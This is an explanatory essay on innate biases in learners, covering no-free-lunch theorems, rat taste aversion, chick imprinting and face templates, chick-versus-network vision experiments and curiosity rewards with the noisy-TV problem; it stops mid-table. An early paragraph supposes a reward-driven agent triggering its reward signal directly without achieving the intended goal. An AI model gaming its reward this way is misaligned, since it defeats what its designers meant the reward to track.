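# Innate biases in learning agents: what they do, and whether they can be designed or must evolve

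## What an inductive bias is and where it can be built in

An inductive bias is anything, other than the data, that makes a learner prefer one generalisation or one behaviour to another. The term does not imply prejudice or error. A learner is any system whose experience changes what it predicts or does, such as a rat, a child or a neural network (a program made of many connected units whose connection strengths change with training). A learner generalises when it applies what it learned from cases it has met to cases it has not. In a much-used definition from 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called a bias any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a later survey of the field and widen it.

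Animals start life with many such biases, and engineers give artificial agents substitutes for them. A learner that began with no preference among patterns could not tell which regularities in its experience matter. A learner driven by reward may also find it easiest to trigger the reward signal directly, without achieving what the signal was meant to track. Innate biases reduce both problems. Researchers disagree about whether people can write down good biases, whether an automatic search can find them, or whether producing them takes selection over many generations.

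### Why data alone never suffice

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be good before tasting it. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight possible bowls. A rule labels each of the eight "good" or "bad", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose the learner tastes six of the eight bowls and finds them all bad. This eliminates 252 rules. The remaining four differ only on the two untasted bowls.

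| Surviving rule | Seventh bowl | Eighth bowl | Mistakes if the guess is "bad, bad" | Mistakes if the guess is "bad, good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | bad | 0 | 1 |
| B | bad | good | 1 | 0 |
| C | good | bad | 1 | 2 |
| D | good | good | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

The two guesses missing from the table give the same result. After six bad bowls, most people would expect a seventh. A learner who instead thought a good one was due would do exactly as well, averaged over the four remaining rules.

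More data do not solve this problem while any case remains unseen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules still fit the data, and at any unseen input kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. In the oatmeal example, n is 8, k is 2 and m is 6, so four rules remain, and two of them give each output at each unseen input.

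In their example, a rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Nearly everyone guesses that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the same three observations and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit them, split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The preference for leaving the number unchanged may be an excellent one, but it did not come from the three observations.

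In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalized this kind of counting in what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems show that if every possible rule is counted equally, all learners have the same average error on unseen cases, which is one half for yes/no questions.

That conclusion depends on counting every rule equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that taking a uniform average over rules amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, since however many bowls one has tasted, the next is still fifty-fifty. They see no reason to grant that assumption, and they keep a weaker result that doesn't need it. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and a different learner does well. So every such learner has a bias and no bias suits all situations, but this doesn't imply that all biases are equally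 good.

The real world looks very unlike one whose rules were drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the difference by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. If coin flips produce the data, the chance that any program shortens them by even 20 bits is below one in 500,000, whereas real datasets can be compressed a great deal. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even before training. Language models with random connection strengths favour the simpler continuation of a number sequence. Networks designed for photographs even generalised on records of airline delays and advertising clicks that the researchers had rearranged into images.

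A preference for simplicity is still a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that what counts as simple depends on the language of description, and that for any preference one can devise a language in which the preferred things have short descriptions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a general formula in which performance depends on how well the learner matches the world. The match is measured by the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the learner and the other describing how likely each possible rule is in the world.

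### Learners that act

Judging oatmeal takes only prediction, but an animal also has to act, and its actions change what it sees next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this situation. An agent observes, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to try actions and compare the results.

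The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The reward function is the fixed rule that scores its situation, and the agent learns to increase that score. The value function is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. For example, a designer might give a chess program a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, so the reward is zero until the game ends. Its value function can still rate some mid-game positions above others, because the program has learned from earlier games which positions tend to lead to wins.

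Fitness is separate from reward and value. It ranks whole lifetimes by reproductive success in nature, or by a score the experimenter chooses in a simulation. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) match the reward function to primary reward in animals, which works through mechanisms that evolution hard-wired, and the value function to secondary reward. An animal acquires secondary reward when something neutral, such as a tin-opener for a cat, comes to predict a primary reward, such as food. An animal never experiences its own fitness, so it has to learn from rewards that accompanied reproductive success in its ancestors' environment.

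Some primary rewards, such as those for exploring or playing, are only indirectly connected with survival. Researchers call these intrinsic rewards. Hungry rats, in an example cited by Singh and colleagues, will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Singh and colleagues also stress that every reward signal arises inside the animal. Even when the reward is food, the brain produces the signal that makes it worth seeking, which is why self-stimulation is possible.

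### Where a bias can sit

The senses are the first place a bias can be built in, since a learner cannot generalise from what it does not take in. Human infants' vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained image-recognition networks on photographs whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved over training as human vision does between birth and the age of 25. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults go by the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A network with ordinary training did so in 34 per cent of the cases where it chose either shape or texture, and the most strongly affected of the new networks did so in 90 per cent. Limiting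 contrast had a much larger effect than blurring. In a version of the experiment where all three limits together gave 85 per cent, the contrast limit alone gave 73 and the blur limit alone 41. After the senses, attention restricts the input further by selecting only part of it for processing.

The order of experience has its own effect. In the same study, Lu and colleagues shuffled the schedule of sharpness, contrast and colour, so that the network trained on the same range of degraded pictures in no particular order. Its preference for shape was markedly weaker. Many of the study's comparisons use one trained network per condition, so the exact percentages are less certain than their direction. The rise in shape preference also appeared in eight other network designs.

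A bias can also be built into a network's structure, meaning which units connect to which. Grimmer notes in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, start with a bias toward locality and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

Two networks with identical structure can still differ in their starting weights, the connection strengths they have before any training. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes a method that searches for good starting weights with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network trains for a few steps on a new classification task. In the outer loop, a simulated evolution alters the compact wiring rules from which each network grows, and favours rules whose networks do well after those few steps. The resulting network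 can't do the task at the start, but its weights let it learn the task in a few steps. Grimmer and others use the terms more generally, with "inner loop" meaning learning within one lifetime and "outer loop" meaning the slower process that changes what each new learner starts with. Meta-learning is the use of an automatic outer loop to improve how a system learns or where it starts.

The learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes of weight, has its own inductive bias. If two clouds of points on a page have a gap between them, infinitely many straight lines separate them without error. Gradient descent, the standard rule, changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. With common ways of measuring error, it drifts towards the line with the widest margin on either side, even though nobody programmed that preference. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026)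 reviews this result and several related ones.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, show a similar effect on memory. They trained a small network from the same starting weights with each of three learning rules, on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. The network trained with Shampoo, a rule that takes into account how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another, had the best average score across the three tasks because it forgot less of the earlier ones. Its internal representation also occupied fewer dimensions. They present this example as closer to a thought experiment than a general finding. They argue that a learning rule can be a practical way to build in a bias when the network's structure is already fixed, for instance when retraining a large finished model.

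The last place to build in a bias is the reward function. Animals have taste preferences from early infancy, and they eagerly eat some foods that meet no obvious bodily need. Two animals with the same senses, brain wiring and available food would form different habits if sweetness rewarded one and bitterness the other. Unlike the other places, the reward function biases what the learner comes to pursue, and it affects what the learner comes to know only through those pursuits.

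### Innate, evolved, and three questions about necessity

"Innate" means present before the individual's own learning, however the trait got there. For example, the filters of a convolutional network are innate to it, even though an engineer put them there. "Evolved" means produced by selection among earlier lifetimes. Grimmer complains that the usual way of training neural networks settles in advance what should be an open debate between empiricists, who credit the mind mostly to general-purpose learning, and nativists, who credit much of it to innate structure.

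The distinction matters because the claim that biases must evolve can mean three different things.

One historical question is whether the biases of animals in fact evolved. The usual rival explanation is that animals learn them early in life. Mid-century drive theory, for example, held that animals explore because exploring once led to food. Singh and colleagues answer that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection, and that exploration keeps its appeal without further food, whereas learned rewards fade when the thing they predict stops coming. This kind of evidence bears only on animals and leaves open how anyone might build a machine.

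Another, practical question is whether evolution, real or simulated, is the only workable way to get such biases. In *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, Scellier (2020) observes that engineers have traditionally crafted biases by hand, and doubts that anyone will reverse-engineer the brain's biases that way because the brain is so complicated. Machine learning made its great gains when programs began to learn computations that people had previously written out, and Scellier suggests that evolving biases might bring similar gains. But an outer loop can also learn biases by gradient descent, with no population or selection, so doubts about designing them by hand are not enough to argue for evolution. The answer may also change as tools improve.

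The claim can also be one of principle, that even with unlimited time, knowledge and computing power, nothing other than selection over generations could supply the biases. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired to compute one rule on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that number unchanged. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population held all possible rules in equal shares, only one creature in 19 survives a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection generalises only if some rules were more common than others at the outset. Ebtekar and colleagues expect this to be the case in nature, with simple molecular processes producing simple functions more often than complicated ones. Selection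 therefore needs a bias to start from, just as a learner or an engineer does, and the question of principle becomes whether it can then produce biases that no other process could.

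## How innate predispositions direct attention and learning in young animals

A rat that falls ill after drinking will later avoid the taste of what it drank, even if a light flashed as it drank, whereas a rat that gets an electric shock in the same circumstances learns to avoid the light. Garcia and Koelling (1966) demonstrated this difference in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Each lick at the spout gave the rat flavoured water and set off a flash and a click. Two groups of rats then became ill, one from X-rays and the other from lithium chloride, a toxic salt. Two more groups received shocks, one of them after a delay, which matters because sickness also comes on slowly. After several sessions, Garcia and Koelling tested the cues separately, offering flavoured water with no flash or click, and unflavoured water with both.

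| Cue tested | Rats made ill | Rats given shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strong avoidance | Little or none |
| Light and noise | Little or none | Strong avoidance |

The rats must have been readier to connect some cues with some consequences. If tastes were just easier to learn about, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste as well. If sickness were just the harsher punishment, the sick rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Most psychologists of the time assumed that the laws of learning were the same whatever an animal was learning about, and Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shock made the rats avoid the size, and illness made them avoid the taste.

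Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the 1966 experiment had no control groups, a weakness textbooks seldom mention. Shock might make a rat wary of any light or sound for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, without the rat learning any association. Domjan and Van Miller found this effect in 1981, but it was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after illness.

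They then ran a version in which it couldn't matter. Each rat got one cue, either a light or a sweet taste, followed once by either illness or shock. The next day it received the other punishment with no cue, so every rat in these groups had suffered both. Four days after that, rats whose light had come before shock almost entirely refused to drink from the spout with the light, and rats whose sweet taste had come before illness refused the sweet water. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

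Adult rats might still have learned the bias during their lives, since stomach trouble follows eating more often than it follows flashing lights. Domjan and colleagues therefore tested five-day-old pups, and then one-day-old pups. A rat's eyes and ears are closed at that age, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard floor instead of the light. Illness made the pups averse to the taste but not the cardboard, while shock made them averse to the cardboard but not the taste. A day-old rat has had almost no chance to learn which sensations go together. The evidence is good but comes from few researchers. Domjan counts about three thousand published reports on taste aversion and fewer than a dozen that test the full set of pairings, nearly half of them from Domjan's own laboratory.

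### Preparedness and its critics

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman placed this result and others like it on a scale he called preparedness. An animal is prepared to learn a connection if it does so after very few pairings, unprepared if it needs many, and contraprepared if it hardly learns no matter how many it gets. Rats are prepared to connect taste with illness and unprepared to connect pressing a lever with food. Seligman's example of contraprepared learning came from Edward Thorndike, who decades earlier had tried to train cats to lick themselves to get out of a box. Although cats often lick themselves, they learned this slowly and badly.

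A year later Seligman extended the idea to human phobias. People fear snakes, spiders and heights far more often than cars or electrical sockets, which do more harm. The best experimental support comes from a study of rhesus monkeys that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka reported in 1989. Laboratory-reared monkeys with no fear of snakes learned to fear them by watching videos of another monkey reacting in terror to a toy snake. Other monkeys watched videos edited so that the same terror seemed to be directed at flowers, and they did not learn to fear flowers.

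One objection is that if the scale defines preparedness by the speed of learning, preparedness can't also explain that speed. The theory needs an independent way to predict which connections an animal is prepared to learn, such as an argument about its ancestors' surroundings, but such arguments are easy to make up afterwards.

Graham Davey raised a different objection to the human experiments in 1995. Before receiving any shocks, volunteers who see pictures of snakes and flowers expect more shocks after the snakes. They may have learned this expectation from stories and warnings, in which case the experiments measured what people already believed. The objection is weaker against the monkey result because the monkeys had not learned about snakes from stories.

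A third difficulty comes from Domjan's work on rat pups. Adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, and researchers usually treat this tolerance of delay as part of the same specialisation. But day-old pups learned only when the lithium injection came immediately after the taste. When it came half an hour later they learned nothing, although they already preferred the right pairings. The term "preparedness" therefore seems to cover several biases that develop separately.

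### Imprinting, and a learner with a crude guide

In taste aversion, innate predispositions determine which kinds of events an animal can associate, and experience determines the particular flavour. Filial imprinting similarly combines predisposition with experience. A newly hatched chick or duckling becomes attached to something it sees early in life and follows it. This is normally the mother, but in a laboratory it can be a rotating red box. A chick might therefore imprint on a sibling, since it is most likely to see other chicks in the nest. Versace (2025) notes that this would be a poor outcome because a hen offers more warmth, more protection and better information about the world.

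In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis kept chicks in the dark and then offered them a choice between a red box and a stuffed hen. The chicks came to prefer the hen, although they had seen neither before. A stuffed hen that the researchers had cut up and rearranged was just as attractive as long as its head and neck were intact. Damage to one region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning about an object they had been exposed to, but did not remove their preference for the hen. So chicks seemed to have two systems, one for learning about objects and another that produced the preference for the hen without that learning.

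Johnson and the psychologist John Morton applied this idea to human infants in 1991. In their two-process account, a newborn has a crude template for faces, which they called Conspec. The template is three dark blobs on a lighter background, in the positions of two eyes and a mouth, and they placed it in the older visual pathways beneath the cortex. It cannot distinguish one person's face from another's. When something in view matches the template, the infant turns its eyes and head to follow it, so it spends far more time looking at faces than it would if it looked around at random.

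The second process, Conlern, is a learner in the cortex that begins with little or no information about faces. It learns about whatever the infant looks at, and the infant has been looking at faces. Over the first two months it learns to distinguish one face from another and takes over control of where the infant looks. Johnson and Morton used this handover to explain why infants' tendency to follow a simple face pattern with their eyes declines at four to six weeks.

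The account is attractive because it requires so little to be innate. The template only needs to be right often enough, in the places where infants grow up, to fill the learner's experience with useful examples, though it can misfire on exaggerated stimuli. The superior colliculus could play this role. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes it as a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats, and that belongs to what Steven Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. The same article describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, which starts with a simple detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing causing the motion is usually a hand, so the detector's output can teach the model to recognise hands. If the model can also find faces, it can then learn to detect the direction of a person's gaze, on the assumption that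 people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

### Do newborns have a template for faces?

Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu reported in 1975 that infants about nine minutes old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow the same features scrambled. Johnson and colleagues later found a similar effect in infants less than an hour old. Newborns also prefer to watch the way animals move. In 2008, Francesca Simion and colleagues found that two-day-old infants looked longer at a film showing only points of light on the joints of a walking hen than at points moving randomly. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues had already found the same preference in newly hatched chicks, whether the points of light came from a hen or a cat. Like the face template, this bias seems to cover a broad category, leaving the young animal to learn the species.

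Simion's group doubts that newborns' preference for faces is specific to faces. Newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half than the lower, including patterns that look nothing like a face. When Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Simion rearranged the features in photographs of faces, newborns showed no preference for the normal face over a scrambled one that was equally top-heavy. A general preference for top-heavy patterns, together with newborns' blurred vision, might be enough to keep them looking at faces.

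Other results don't easily fit that proposal. Teresa Farroni and colleagues found in 2005 that newborns' preference for an upright face pattern disappeared when the blobs were light and the background dark. Reversing the contrast leaves the pattern just as top-heavy, but it no longer resembles eyes and a mouth under ordinary light. In chicks, Orsola Rosa-Salva and colleagues reported a preference for face-like patterns over other equally top-heavy patterns.

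Chicks are useful here because researchers can hatch them in darkness, whereas human newborns have usually seen many faces before anyone tests them. According to Neuroscience News' *Innate Brain Mechanism for Face Recognition Discovered*, some neurons in week-old chicks that had never seen a face responded to three dots arranged like eyes and a mouth. This is good evidence for something close to a template in chicks. For human newborns, the top-heavy account and the template account are both still possible, and a mixture of the two would not be surprising.

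The two-process account works with either a face template or a bias toward top-heavy, dark-on-light patterns, since both would direct an infant's attention to faces about equally well in the first weeks. The dispute is about how much information evolution had to supply.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same world

A harder question about Conlern, the learning half of the account, is how much a learner that starts with almost nothing can get from a newborn's experience. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has spent more than a decade developing a way to find out. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, and the chicks imprinted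 on it. In the second week, the screens showed this object from eleven new angles, each time opposite an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The chicks still spent more time near the familiar object, even when the unfamiliar one more closely resembled, pixel by pixel, what they had seen in the first week. Wood concluded that the ability to recognise objects from new angles was built into the newborn brain.

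The group has since withdrawn that conclusion because of a set of experiments with artificial networks. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and trained networks on unlabelled images from a camera in the chick's head. They then tested whether a simple classifier, using a network's output, could distinguish the two objects when shown from angles not used to train the classifier. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

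Part of the ability came from the networks' structure alone. Before any training, convolutional networks scored 60 per cent with ten layers and 76 per cent with 34. Training raised the ten-layer network's score to 89 per cent but added only about four points to the 34-layer network's. A four-layer network started near chance and reached 77 per cent by learning to represent pictures similarly if they appeared within about a third of a second of each other. Transformers, which have far fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, also learned the task by this method. Most of the networks that learned from timing did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks.

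The classifier weakens the comparison with chicks, because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects and the chicks had no labels. Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They measured how well a network that had seen only the first object could reconstruct each object. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers still reconstructed the familiar object better.

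Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether transformers sort new objects by shape or by colour. Before training, all of them sorted by colour. After training on a virtual chick's views of a chamber with a single object, all but the smallest sorted by shape. The variety of views mattered more than the number of objects. Shuffling the order of these views prevented the change, and fixing the chick's head in place weakened it. In the full version of the experiment, nine out of ten further transformers of one size learned to sort by shape, compared with four out of ten when the chick could only jump between positions to the left and right of the object. Convolutional networks learned to sort by shape in every restricted version except the one with shuffled views, so their built-in structure made up for missing experience.

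Pandey and colleagues present this as evidence that a generic learner can acquire shape perception with no innate knowledge of shape. The result is impressive, but the learner had more help than "generic" suggests:

- The virtual chick kept its eyes on the object whenever it walked across the chamber. This is just the sort of attention that Conspec or imprinting would have to produce in a real animal, and here the programmers wrote it in.
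- The training method assumed that things seen close together in time belong together. That is a good assumption about the world, but the network did not learn it.
- The software randomly changed or removed the colours in many training pictures, which amounts to telling the network that colour is unreliable. In separate tests on video from cameras worn by people, transformers trained without these colour changes never stopped sorting by colour.

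The 2025 study partly answers the last of these points. An artificial retina with colour vision only near its centre, like the human eye, could replace the colour changes. But the researchers tested this retina on human video, and chickens, unlike people, have more colour receptors than rods, so it is not known whether it would work for a chick. If it does, the bias toward shape would come from the eye rather than the brain, but it would still be innate. Wood (2026), a conference abstract by Samantha Wood, describes the group's view in similar terms, as general-purpose networks inside specialised bodies.

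### What the networks missed

The networks in those studies learned from pictures that someone else had collected. When the group gave networks control of a virtual body, the results were much worse. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, trained 312 such agents with built-in rewards for novelty. Every chick imprinted, compared with 37 per cent of the agents, and 87 per cent of the chicks recognised the object from new angles, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Novelty may be the wrong drive for this task, because a chick stays with its object as the object becomes familiar and the reward for novelty runs out.

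In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) wrote a better drive by hand. Their agents received more reward the more of their view the object filled, and nearly all of them learned to approach it. The researchers raised each chick or agent with one object against one background, then changed the background. The chicks still recognised the object, but the agents did not, because they had learned object and background as one thing. Larger networks, memory, a motion-sensitive retina and ten times as much training did not help. Visual networks that other laboratories had already trained on huge collections of images did not help either. Parts of these networks did separate the object from its background, but the agents did not learn to use that information.

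Together with the passive experiments, this suggests that seeing may be the easier part to learn. The agents lacked a reason to follow the object rather than the whole scene. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the missing piece is an innate rule that groups together whatever moves together. Their attempts to supply one did not work, so this remains a guess.

In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise solid-looking objects but not line drawings of them. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024) report in *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains* that transformers fail on line drawings in the same way, but convolutional networks do not. A shared failure is better evidence of a shared method than a shared success, because many different methods can succeed at an easy task.

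### What a matched experiment can establish

Wood argued in 2013 that the chick had seen too little to have learned the ability, so it must be innate. A network that learns the same ability from the same views shows that they contain enough to learn it from, but not that the chick learned it that way. Pandey and colleagues say that their ingredients are sufficient and may not be necessary. A network's failure to learn the ability shows even less, since another network might succeed.

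A more direct test is to raise chicks in a world that contradicts the supposed bias. Wood, Tomer Ullman, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues did this for object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object stays where it went. The LessWrong post *Wood's new preprint on object permanence* discusses the experiment. The chicks grew up watching objects vanish behind one screen and come out from behind another thousands of times, and never saw an object behave normally. They still searched as if hidden objects stayed put. A learner that relied only on what it had seen since hatching would have expected the opposite.

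But the visual system could start learning before a chick hatches or a baby is born. Waves of spontaneous activity already sweep across the retina, and they have a structure in space and time that it could learn from. Pandey and colleagues suggest that these waves might shape a general-purpose learner into something like a convolutional network before it has seen any light. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated prenatal input organise themselves in ways that resemble a newborn's visual system.

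Experiments have shown that animals can learn from sound before birth, so a preference present at hatching may not be purely instinctive. Gilbert Gottlieb found that newly hatched mallard ducklings prefer the call of a mallard mother to that of a hen. Ducklings that he had muted in the egg and kept apart from others did not show this preference. To develop it, they needed to hear duckling calls, normally including their own, before they hatched.

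The mallard's preference is therefore not innate, though practically every wild mallard has it. Retinal waves are a stranger case because the embryo itself generates the data it learns from, so evolution may have shaped the data as well as the learner. Silencing the waves in the egg and then testing the chicks on the first object they see would show how much of their vision depends on the waves.

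## Curiosity and the attraction of unpredictable noise

Pak and colleagues trained virtual chicks with a built-in reward for novelty, and few of the chicks imprinted. Engineers usually use such rewards as a substitute for curiosity. They are popular because many tasks, such as a chess game where only a win is rewarded, give an agent no other reward for a long time.

The most common version pays the agent for failing to predict. While the agent learns its policy, it also trains a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the model's error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed this in 1991. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the following form:

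reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent observes at time t, aₜ is its action, and xₜ₊₁ is its next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features, and f is the model's prediction of the next observation's features. The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. As the model improves in a familiar place, the reward there shrinks, and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

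Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents never received the game's score, yet they outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the features used. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, every hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life brings back the opening wall, which the agent can already predict, so it learned to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suspect that this method works partly because designers arrange games so that progress brings new sights.

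### A screen full of coin flips

Suppose an agent can either watch a screen or walk down a corridor. On each visit the screen shows a fresh coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 however the coin lands, so the squared error stays at 0.25. The corridor contains something the agent can learn to predict. The squared error there also starts at 0.25, but it halves with each visit.

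| Visit | Screen: error | Corridor: error | Screen: fall in error by next visit | Corridor: fall in error by next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Total over ten visits | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

From the second visit on, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the screen than from the corridor. It will therefore end up in front of the screen, where it learns nothing. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error gets no reward from the screen, and gets reward from the corridor only until its model has learned the corridor. After that, it has no reason to stay in either place.

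*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can fail. The model may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or its training may have gone badly. The error is a good guide to where to explore only in the first case.

Researchers call this trap the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent watching static on a television. Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in any of the games in their large-scale study, so they set out to create it in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal, but when they added a curiosity reward based on prediction error, it usually learned to reach the goal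 every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents that trained for long enough still learned to reach the goal consistently. The thought experiment had suggested a stronger attraction, though these agents also had a reward at the goal to draw them away from the television.

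The same problem later occurred without a television. The researchers had set *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, to repeat the player's previous action at random moments. Near a doorway, the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity averaged 2,497.

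### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

One remedy is to keep the formula and change the features. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict where each leaf goes, and doesn't need to. They wanted features that include whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not the leaves.

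To get such features, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. A second network predicts the features of the next observation, and its error is the reward.

This fails when the agent has the remote control. To infer that the agent pressed the button, the network has to detect that the picture changed, so its features include the television again. Half of the comparison in the nine-room maze used features of this kind, and the television slowed those agents too.

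The car is also a problem, because its approach provides little information about what the agent just did. Training therefore does little to make the network represent it. Burda and colleagues mention this as a possible drawback. The method was meant to capture two kinds of change, but the training signal directly favours only the kind the agent controls.

### Asking a question with a fixed answer

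The second 2018 paper takes the randomness out of the prediction problem. In random network distillation, one network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. Another network learns to produce the same list from the same observation. Its error is larger on observations unlike those it has trained on, and that error is the agent's reward. The correct list depends only on the observation, so it doesn't matter whether the agent could have predicted what came next.

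On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents given both this reward and the game's own score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best of them often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would often keep jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations keep looking new to an agent because they are hard to get into and so stay rare in its experience.

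The method also did little to help with long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, but the reward for novelty was too small to make it pass up the easier doors.

Repeated flips of a single coin would not trap this agent for long, because it would soon have seen both heads and tails. A screen with hundreds of random pixels could, because it almost never shows the same picture twice. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) similarly explains that a bonus can trap an agent in front of a television that shows an endless series of new images, even if it would not trap the agent in front of one that flips among a few preset images.

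### Rewarding progress

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of its error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as the first proposed solution to the problem. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later used it in a robot, which divided its possible situations into regions and tracked how fast its error was falling in each. Researchers call this kind of reward "learning progress."

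Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, measures how many bits the learner saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. A thousand coin flips take about a thousand bits to describe, however long the learner studies them. A sequence of a thousand alternating heads and tails also takes a thousand bits until the learner notices the pattern, and then it takes only a few.

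Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The obvious shortcut, comparing the model's error on an observation just before and just after training on it, can reward an agent even when its predictions get worse. Suppose the coin lands heads and training moves the predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent collects a reward of 0.09, but the expected error on the next flip rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

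Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this shortcut against several other rewards in a world much like the example above. It is a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same picture. In the right half, every pixel is a fresh coin flip on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the prediction error of the agent's model on the left half. A model that had learned nothing and guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

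| What the agent's reward depends on | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
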